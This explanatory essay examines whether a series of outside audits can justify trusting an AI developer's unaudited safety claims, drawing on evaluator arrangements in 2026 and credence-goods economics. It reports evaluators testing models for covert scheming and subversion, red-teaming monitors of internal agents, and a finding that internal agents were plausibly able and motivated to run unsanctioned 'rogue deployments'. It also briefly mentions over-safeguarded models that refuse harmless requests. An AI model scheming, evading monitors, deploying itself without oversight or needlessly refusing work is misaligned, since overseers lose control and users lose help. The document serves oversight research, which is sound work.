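# Whether multiple independent audits can certify an AI developer's safety claims

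## What developers claim about safety and who checks it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish safety documents. A system card describes how a model performed in tests before release, and a risk report sets out the company's case about the dangers its models pose. Most of the evidence behind these documents stays inside the company. A few outside organisations have examined parts of it, usually one model or one document at a time. People in AI governance disagree about whether a series of such examinations can justify belief in claims that nobody outside the company has checked.

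Suppose outside auditors examined a developer's last four models and largely confirmed the company's claims about them. The developer then releases a fifth model, and no outsider has reviewed its system card. A hospital wants to use the model to draft discharge letters, an insurer has to price the hospital's liability cover, and a health ministry has to decide whether to allow the purchase. None of them can rerun the tests, and they would learn little from a year of use without incident, because the failures that worry them may be rare or hidden. Economists call a product like this a credence good. If they believe the developer's claims about this unexamined model because earlier audits of the developer went well, they are exercising developer-level trust. How reasonable that is depends partly on what the developer is claiming.

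### Four kinds of safety claim

Some safety claims are about what a model cannot or will not do. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests models for covert scheming, to assess four claims. The blogger thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that strong evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) do not elicit subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. A single successful attempt would refute this claim, but even a hundred failed attempts would show only that these testers could not elicit the behaviour with the methods and time they had. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such results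 beyond the specific settings of the tests.

Developers also make claims about how well their safeguards hold. OpenAI's list includes the claim that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The natural way to check such a claim is to attack the safeguard. In March 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal AI agents by attacking them, a project listed in METR's *Featured Research*. The attacker needs the working safeguard rather than a description of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concedes in its account of outside assessment that documents describe the intended design and give limited insight into how a system performs under stress.

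Claims about the company itself, including how it trains, monitors and uses its models and how fast it is progressing, are harder to test. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the Opus 5.5 system card that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. In the Haiku 5.5 card, the figure was 1.7. METR, which worked on the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, estimated 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it counted new models Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's 1.7 lies inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so METR's result does not show that Anthropic's figure was wrong. But nobody could have produced either figure by testing Haiku 5.5. METR needed training and compute data, results from unreleased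 models and interviews with staff. It also compared a private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Another item on OpenAI's list, that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is of the same type. An evaluator can only settle it from records. For example, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents involves transcripts, employee interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

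Developers also make promises about their future conduct. In October 2026, Anthropic promised not to veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Nobody can confirm such a promise when it is made. Checking it requires someone who is there when an unwelcome finding turns up and is free to tell outsiders what the company did about it.

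In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, objects that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. A review from the spring supports her objection. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research and development. The argument relied on a survey of model use, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing. Because this finding does not establish that the conclusion is false, a hospital that wants a yes or no answer does not get one from the review.

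### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

People in the field use these four words loosely. An evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It produces a result, such as the share of tasks the model solved, but does not establish what that result means for safety.

Verification checks a developer's claim against evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do this. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, which exposes implementation errors. An assessor can also check whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures. For example, a quiz on pathogens may test knowledge of general microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Or the assessor can trace the whole argument from results to conclusion and look for weak inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of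 danger as evidence that there is no danger.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Under that definition, testing a public product from outside is not an audit, and neither is reading internal files without a standard to compare them against.

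A certification is a public statement by an auditor or an accredited body that a claim holds or that a developer meets a standard. Others rely on it without repeating the check, and the hospital would like to have one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed a programme to accredit auditors as something still to be built. Evaluators who spoke to NPR said their field has no common standards for how they work with developers or what their reports include.

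An auditor can examine a model or the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues want the company examined, because risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm inside the company even if it never reaches a customer. They call it an abstraction error to judge the whole from one component. They also propose a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit supports. If an audit covers how the company tests, records and decides, rather than the fourth model alone, it also gives the hospital evidence about the process behind the fifth model, as long as that process hasn't changed.

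Buck, who works at Redwood Research and posts on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and the UK AI Security Institute generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer who works through a developer's risk report is analysing evidence, most of which the developer collected. Buck suspects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will generate only a small subset of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. If he is right, auditors will mostly judge arguments based on data they did not gather, so it will matter whether they can at least inspect the underlying records.

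### Who the outside evaluators are and what they see

METR has published more reviews than any other body discussed here, and they show how access has worked in the better cases. For a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the evidence in it was generally clearly represented. Eight weeks later, in its critical review of the automated-research section, METR rejected the argument in another Anthropic document. Anyone counting "audits passed" would have to decide how to count these two reviews.

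METR also obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint study in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the agents working inside these companies were plausibly both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate on their own without any human knowing. In Buck's classification, the study leaves some findings unattributed and deliberately makes developers very hard to compare. An insurer therefore cannot use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one, though the four competitors may well have refused to take part otherwise.

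The other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for scheming, SecureBio tests for dangerous biological capabilities, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs an industry group of evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. Among commercial firms, Accenture has entered the field through its AI business, Faculty. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI announced an earlier arrangement with the US AI Safety Institute that let developers have their models tested and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

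Most pre-release testing happens fast. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model. SecureBio had reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio's four days are hard to reconcile with the Frontier Model Forum's statement that developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors based on what will produce the most meaningful results.

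What gets published depends on the developer's contract with the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues describe custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Some evaluators post full reports on their own websites. Other assessments are only mentioned in the developer's system card, with little detail on how the evaluator reached the result.

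### The commitments of September 2026 and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and pledging to have independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful ones. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Within a week Anthropic had chosen Accenture, whose work it will fund directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The plan was for an "embedded evaluator" with access comparable to an employee's, who could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that the details were still being worked out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

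The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, followed on 29 September. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls on their models and an internal team to make sure the controls work, as well as outside evaluation.

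Agreements with evaluators came in October and November. Reuters reported the terms at Anthropic, and thezvi those at OpenAI:

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public |
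| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Early stage, more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

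Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Withholding model architecture from evaluators leaves part of that gap open. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes this restriction to a fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for competitors. It adds that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it.

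OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and it gives each evaluator what its assessment requires. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. This restriction matters especially for claims about company conduct, because interviews are often the best evidence of how a company behaves. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

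The acceleration study that METR published on 5 November was separate from these arrangements and began well before evaluators were embedded, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It still shows what outside readers can expect when evaluators have deep access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Buck calls this pattern of drawing public conclusions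 from private evidence "evidence-laundering", and says he means no insult by it. The hospital may still be better off than it was with the developer's word alone, but it now has to take METR's word.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the White House announced dates for the accord on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor who starts on schedule may therefore have no agreed minimum to audit against for the first month.

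## What economics says about quality that buyers can never check

The hospital, the insurer and the health ministry all depend on someone else's account of how safe the model is. Economists have studied buyers in this position since the 1970s, mostly with doctors and car mechanics in mind. They sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, after consuming it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even after consuming them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey whose model later experiments have used, reports that Darby and Karni gave repair services as a typical example.

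An AI model has features of all three. The hospital can compare prices before it signs, and within a few weeks it will know whether the discharge letters read well. But when the contract ends, it may still not know whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

### Two meanings of "credence good"

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two ways economists use the term "credence good". In one group of studies, the buyer does not know what he needs. A driver whose car has broken down cannot tell whether it needs oil or a new engine, though he can see afterwards whether it runs. In the other group, the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it. The usual examples are organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. A tomato grown with pesticides may look and taste the same as one grown without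 them.

AI safety mostly resembles the tomato example. The hospital knows it wants a model that does not work covertly against its instructions, from a company that really ran the tests it reports, but it can't observe whether it received one. AI safety also partly resembles the mechanic example, because the developer has a better idea than the hospital of how much testing a letter-writing model needs. But the classic complaint about mechanics, that they sell engines to people who needed oil, has only a weak counterpart in AI, which is a model so heavily safeguarded that it refuses harmless requests.

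The best-known model and the largest experiment are both about the mechanic, so their results apply only partly to AI. The AI case is harder in one way, because a driver notices when a repair has failed, while a hospital may never notice that a safeguard doesn't work. But outside checks should be worth more to buyers of AI than to drivers, provided the checks can establish what the developer supplied. A driver with proof that the mechanic replaced the engine still doesn't know whether it needed replacing. Buyers of AI are more like the shopper, who knows everything he wanted to know once he has proof of how the farm grew the tomato.

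### How a mechanic can cheat, and two remedies

Numbers from the later experiment help illustrate Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. Half of all broken cars have a minor fault, which a cheap repair fixes. The other half have a major fault, which only an expensive repair fixes. The expensive repair also fixes minor faults. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 and the expensive one costs him 6. A running car is worth 10 to its owner and a broken one is worth nothing. The mechanic posts a price for each repair, and the owner decides whether to bring the car in. If he does, he has to accept whatever the mechanic recommends. The mechanic then finds the fault, does one of the repairs and sends a bill.

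The mechanic can cheat in three ways:

- **Undertreatment** means doing the cheap repair on a car with a major fault. The owner pays and still has a broken car.
- **Overtreatment** means doing the expensive repair on a car with a minor fault. The car runs, but 4 units of parts and labour have gone to waste.
- **Overcharging** means doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. Nothing is wasted, but the owner loses money, and owners who expect this may stop coming.

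If nothing restrains the mechanic, he does the cheap repair on every car and bills for the expensive one. Owners foresee this, so they expect the repair to work only half the time, which makes it worth 5 to them on average. In the experiment each side gets 1.6 by walking away, and prices are whole numbers, so an owner will pay at most 3. That leaves the mechanic with a profit of 1, less than he gets by walking away. Nobody trades, although honest repairs would be worth 10 and cost 4 on average.

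One remedy is verifiability, which means that the owner can observe and prove which repair the mechanic did. The mechanic then can't bill for work he hasn't done. He can still choose the wrong repair, and whether he wants to depends on his prices. If he charges 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, he earns 4 on the first and 2 on the second, so he does the cheap repair on every car. If he charges 4 and 10, he earns more on the expensive repair and does that every time. At 6 and 10 he earns 4 either way and has no reason to lie about the fault. Owners can work this out from the price list and will pay more to a mechanic whose prices give him no reason to cheat, so his best choice is to post 6 and 10 and be honest.

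The other remedy is liability, which in this theory means that the mechanic cannot leave a major fault unfixed. He can still bill for the expensive repair every time, and he does. Owners expect this, so they ignore the lower price and treat the higher one as a flat fee, for which they will pay up to 8. Since the fee is the same whatever he does, the mechanic would lose money by installing an unnecessary new engine. He does the cheapest repair that works, at an average cost of 4, and earns 4. The bill may still list work he did not do, but the owner knew the price in advance and gets a running car.

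Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either remedy is enough, with no loss of efficiency, if customers are alike and must stay with the mechanic who examined them. If customers can cheaply go elsewhere after the diagnosis, the flat fee stops working, because a rival can attract owners whose cars have minor faults by offering only the cheap repair at a lower price. If customers differ and a mechanic without competitors can offer several price lists, he may diagnose some of them honestly and sell the rest the expensive repair whether or not they need it.

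Verifiability also requires customers to know what each repair costs the mechanic, which the two economists themselves call "obviously a very strong assumption". A hospital does not know what a thorough evaluation costs a developer. Developers also don't usually sell careful and careless testing as separately priced items, so the hospital has no margins to compare. Even if an audit established exactly what the developer had done, the price mechanism that keeps the mechanic honest would be missing.

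The liability assumption is just as demanding. The mechanic in the model cannot undertreat, which assumes that the law works perfectly and immediately. In practice, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the seller and prove it. A car that won't start is good evidence, but a safeguard that would fail under attack leaves nothing to show a court if nobody attacks it.

### What happened when 936 people played the game

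Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 undergraduates, who earned an average of 14 euros. Participants played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. The experiment switched four features on and off in every combination: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Reputation meant that customers could recognise a seller and remember how she had treated them, though not how she had treated others. Competition let customers choose among all four sellers after seeing their prices.

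In the working-paper version, which has the same main title, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) report efficiency for all 16 conditions. Efficiency here is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved, over and above what its members would have got by walking away:

| Protection for customers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
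|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

In markets without reputation or competition, liability raised the share of customers who traded from 45% to 82%. Verifiability did not help in the same setting, although theory had predicted it would work equally well. Sellers whose work was verifiable undertreated 60% of the customers who needed the expensive service, compared with 53% where customers had no protection.

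The sellers' prices explain much of this. Only 4% of the price lists under verifiability gave sellers the same margin on both services. The most popular list, at about 40%, charged 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. It earned the seller 2 more on the cheap service, but it looks fair because it would split the gains equally between the buyer and an honest seller. Customers accepted such prices anyway and, on average, ended up with less than if they had walked away.

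Dulleck and colleagues found that 27% of sellers supplied the right quality in all 16 rounds, even with no protection in place and no incentive to be honest. Theory predicts that none would. Some developers may likewise care about safety for its own sake, but knowing this helps customers little if they can't tell which ones do.

The experiment is weaker evidence against audits than it looks, even though an audit resembles verifiability more than liability. Verifiability in the laboratory only stopped sellers from billing for a service they had not supplied. Customers learned what they had received after the deal was done, and they could not refuse to pay. A hospital that sees an audit before signing can still walk away. The last column of the table is also closer to the AI market, where buyers choose among a few well-known developers. There, efficiency was 46% under verifiability, compared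 with 14% without any protection, an improvement less than half as large as the one liability achieved.

Newer experiments support both parts of this interpretation. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same basic numbers in single-round markets where four experts competed for four customers. Among human players, liability again improved efficiency and verifiability did not. In another version, experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as their own profit or the efficiency of the whole market. When customers could see that objective before choosing an expert, efficiency rose to very high levels even without liability or verifiability. The gains disappeared when the objective was hidden.

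That result gives some support to auditing the company as well as its models. Customers did not need to check each service once they knew the objective that governed all of them. However, the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one. Someone would have to establish a developer's real objective from its records and conduct, which is much harder than reading it on a screen.

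### Why reputation needs someone to find out

Developer-level trust is a form of reputation, and reputation did poorly in the laboratory. On its own, it had no statistically significant effect on efficiency in any row of the table. More worryingly, being able to recognise sellers made customers without protection more trusting. They traded 63% of the time rather than 45%, but the sellers undertreated just as much as before. The sellers earned more, and the customers were no better off.

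Dulleck and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments on experience goods, where reputation worked well. They suggest that the results differ because buyers of an experience good always find out when the seller has cheated them. In the credence-goods game, a seller who supplies the cheap service to everyone is caught only by the half of customers who needed the expensive one. The other half are satisfied and may come back.

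A hospital that uses an AI model would catch far fewer failures than that, so it would form a good opinion of the developer from experience that would almost certainly have looked good whatever the model's quality.

Someone outside the transaction can supply the missing feedback. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a Swiss study in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists. Fifty of them recommended treatment. The researchers could count these false recommendations because they already knew the patient's teeth were fine, which an ordinary patient would not have known. Feedback from other customers can also help. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but giving them a way to diagnose their own problem did not.

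Jill McCluskey's 2000 model of organic food draws the two strands together. High quality survives in her market only if customers buy repeatedly and an outside party monitors the producers. A simple calculation shows why neither is enough without the other. Suppose a farm earns a profit of *m* each season from selling organic tomatoes and could make an extra *s* by secretly using pesticides. A monitor catches a cheating farm with probability *q*, and its customers then leave for good. The farm values next season's profit at a fraction *d* of this season's. Cheating does not pay as long as

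*q* × *d* × *m* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *s*.

The left-hand side is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of the future business the farm would lose. If *m* is 2, *s* is 4 and *d* is 0.9, that future business is worth 18, so the monitor has to catch at least 22% of cheating to keep the farm honest. Without a monitor, *q* is zero, and no amount of future business is enough to keep the farm honest. If customers never return, the farm has no future business to lose, and getting caught costs it nothing unless someone can also fine it.

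AI developers do have repeat customers, but *q*, the chance that a false claim is caught, has been close to zero. The best economic argument for outside audits is that they could raise it. An auditor who catches false claims often enough gives the developer a reason to make true ones, even about a model the auditor hasn't examined yet, as long as the developer expects someone to examine that model or its successors later.

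The formula also shows how this could fail. Because *q* is the chance that *customers* learn of a false claim, an auditor who finds one but is not allowed to publish it adds nothing to *q*. Deterrence also fails if a developer would gain more from cheating than it could lose. If skipping a month of safety tests would win it a lead over its rivals worth 20 in this example, even certain detection would not deter it, because the business at stake is worth only 18.

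Organic food is also easier to monitor than AI. "Organic" describes how a farm grows its produce, and an inspector can check the fields, the storeroom and the purchase records. The most similar AI claims are about the company's own conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it reports or monitored its internal agents. But even an auditor with full access cannot directly observe that a model will not attempt subversion, so in this respect the product remains partly a credence good for the auditor too. Audits can therefore raise *q* a lot for claims about the developer's conduct, but much less for claims about how its model will behave.

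### A truthful certificate that few buyers can use

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows how the better product may lose even if auditors do their job perfectly and everything they certify is true.

Two companies compete for users, and each decides whether to offer a reliable or an unreliable model. A reliable model costs more to develop and run, and it is slower. A company that builds one can buy a certificate, which is always truthful, and can pay more to make it easier to understand. Even so, only some users understand it. The rest ignore it and choose by price and speed. They would benefit from the reliable model, but they won't pay extra for it.

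Let *v* be the value of reliability to a user, *l* the cost to the user of a slower model, *c* the extra cost of running it, and *λ* the fraction of users who understand the certificate. Leaving aside what development and certification cost, the profit formulas in the preprint imply that offering the reliable model against an unreliable rival pays only if

*λv* > *l* + *c*.

Suppose reliability is worth 4 to each user, the reliable model's slowness reduces its value to them by 1, and the extra running cost is 1 per user. Each user who switched to the reliable model would then create a net benefit of 2. But if only a quarter of users understand the certificate, the market values reliability at only 1. That offsets the slowness but leaves nothing to cover the extra running cost. At least half of users would have to understand the certificate for the company to break even.

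The company could spend money on improving understanding. Suppose it costs 0.5 per user in the market to get another quarter of users to understand, with costs rising steeply after that, and that users have a moderate attachment to one provider or the other. The company then does best by raising understanding from 25% to about 32%. Its profit per user in the market would be 0.74 before development costs, compared with 1 if it offered an unreliable model like its rival. So both companies offer unreliable models, although users and companies together would be better off with one reliable provider as long as developing its model cost less than about 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, and it occurs even though nobody lies and the auditors make no mistakes.

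The trap fits the reviews that outsiders have published so far. A hospital buying a model for discharge letters would need a specialist to explain what METR's criticism of Anthropic's case on automated research means for that use. Unless many buyers have such specialists, a review will have little effect on a developer's sales, whether it is good or bad.

The preprint probably overstates the difficulty in one way, because buyers who can't read an audit can copy those who can. The hospital might buy only what its insurer will cover or what the ministry has approved, and then one competent reader serves thousands of buyers. A pass-or-fail seal would have a similar effect. In the model's terms, both raise *λ*, but a seal also omits most of what the auditor learned, and buyers who follow it depend entirely on where the auditor set the passing standard.

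The model is also too optimistic about certification. When both companies offer reliable AI models, neither has any reason to buy a certificate, because it would no longer attract customers from the other. Real buyers would then have no evidence that either company was being careful, and each company would be tempted to cut corners. The model rules this out by assuming that each company chooses its quality once and can't change it later. It also assumes that certificates are true, so it doesn't cover auditors who depend on the developer for their fees.

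Liability makes the unreliable model more expensive to offer, even if no users understand the certificate, because the company expects to pay for some of the harm. With the numbers above, an expected payment of 1 per user of the unreliable model cancels the extra running cost of the reliable one, and the share of users who need to understand the certificate falls from a half to a quarter. Another option is minimum standards, which force both companies to be reliable. This is worth the cost where almost every use is high-stakes, but wasteful where many people only want help with brainstorming.

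Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the tools by reducing a developer's liability if it meets certain audit requirements. The laboratory results are a reason for caution, because liability was the only protection that worked reliably. The proposal would trade some of it for audits, a kind of protection that worked only under favourable conditions. This trade makes sense if courts would rarely have held the developer liable anyway, or if the audits prevent more harm than the lost liability would have.

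### Victims who never bought anything, and harms too rare to learn from

In all of these economic models, the person who suffers from poor quality is the person who paid, such as the driver left with a broken car. With AI, they are often different people. A hospital may buy a model that a doctor uses, and a patient may take the wrong dose as a result. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims may have no connection to the developer or any of its customers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the organisation that buys a system, the people who use it and the people it harms may all be different, but they leave this out of their equations.

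Better information for buyers does not solve this problem. In the example above, reliability was worth 4. Suppose 3 of those 4 units come from avoiding harm to other people. A buyer who understands the certificate perfectly but considers only its own interests will value reliability at 1, less than the 2 it costs, and will choose the unreliable model. A hospital has a duty of care to its patients and may well treat their interests as its own, but a company that buys a coding assistant has much less reason to consider strangers whom a misused model might hurt. For harms like these, the important readers of an audit are governments, courts and insurers.

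The other gap is that customers in the experiment found out after every round whether the service had worked, while serious AI failures may be so rare that buyers learn little from several years without one. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that a developer's models are safe or that they carry a 1% chance each year of a serious failure. After four years without a failure, which may feel like a solid record, the probability that the models are dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 49%.

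Pooling buyers' experience would help with some of these harms. If a thousand hospitals used the model and each had a separate 1% risk of failure per year, about ten would have failures each year, and someone who collected the reports would soon see a pattern. Pooling does not help with failures that happen everywhere at once, or with those so large that they must not happen even once. Liability is also weaker in these cases, because a developer cannot pay for more harm than its assets cover. This is one reason some people want developers to carry insurance.

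## The case for trusting a developer that has passed audits

People who want auditors to examine whole companies argue that a company changes more slowly than its models do. When a developer releases its fifth model, it still has most of the same staff, the same security and the same procedure for deciding whether a model is ready.

The policy researcher Dean Ball relies on a similar contrast when he argues for regulating companies rather than models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that future models may learn continually, which would make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. AEF-1 says an evaluation often needs 20 business days. A developer could release about four updates in that time, so nobody could test every version this way. Ball adds that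 legal definitions of frontier models quickly become outdated. Many written before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would have failed to cover them.

### What a test of one model leaves out

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an accurate finding about a model can mislead people about its developer. For example, auditors might correctly report that the model writing a hospital's discharge letters is well controlled. But the developer might also run research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product, and one of these may be far more dangerous than the model the auditors examined.

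The letter-writing model may also change. The developer can relax a filter, connect a new tool or route some requests to a different model without retraining anything. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software has it carry out a long chain of actions. A developer may also protect its public service well but its stored models badly, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the safeguards the auditors had tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

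Some risks arise before release. The rogue deployments that METR thought plausible would begin with agents working inside the company, where no customer could see them. Brundage and colleagues also point to developers such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which puts little priority on releasing anything. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased system, but auditors with access to the company could check its computing records for large undisclosed training runs.

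Brundage and colleagues include a company's informal habits in the governance they ask auditors to examine. An auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain from a favourable conclusion, can better judge how far to rely on it. Staff who expect outsiders to ask such questions may also put stronger safeguards in place earlier, which would benefit even models the auditors never examine.

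Other industries already work partly this way. Financial auditors check a company's internal controls as well as the figures in its accounts, and aviation engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it. These are only analogies, so someone would still have to show that AI developers with well-run release procedures go on to release safer models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

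An audit of a company could mean anything from three weeks of testing and an organisation chart to permanent access to every computer. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit report state an AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know how much the auditors checked and how much they assumed.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
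|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months, with internal records and interviews across departments | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
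| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and decision, over several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has a completely new way of evading the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

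At AAL-1, the auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They would probably notice an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents, but they could easily miss one between the documents and what staff do.

AAL-2 is meant to close part of that gap. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare release checklists with what staff tell them. They can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. These faults are habitual, so their absence is useful evidence about the company's next model too.

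An AAL-1 audit gives much less reason to trust the developer as a whole. Brundage and colleagues say that its conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal relatively little about the company overall. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. If the four earlier audits in the hospital's case were at AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues would not regard them as strong evidence about the fifth model. The embedded evaluators who arrived in autumn 2026 have some of what AAL-2 calls for, including months of access and conversations with staff. Their work would reach AAL-2 only if they also verified most of the developer's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough.

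Neither of the lower levels is designed to catch a company that lies. After a pass at AAL-2, the hospital knows that the developer is careful, but the auditors have presumed that the developer is honest. Auditors don't test that presumption until AAL-3, where they can look anywhere and use computing records to search for hidden training runs. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. They drew on arms control to design AAL-4 for such cases, with a possible agreement between the United States and China in mind.

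For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Under that rule, a developer could not withhold a damaging record and still receive a clean report.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks". They want every certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model, and to say which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certification would lose some or all of its force until an auditor had looked again.

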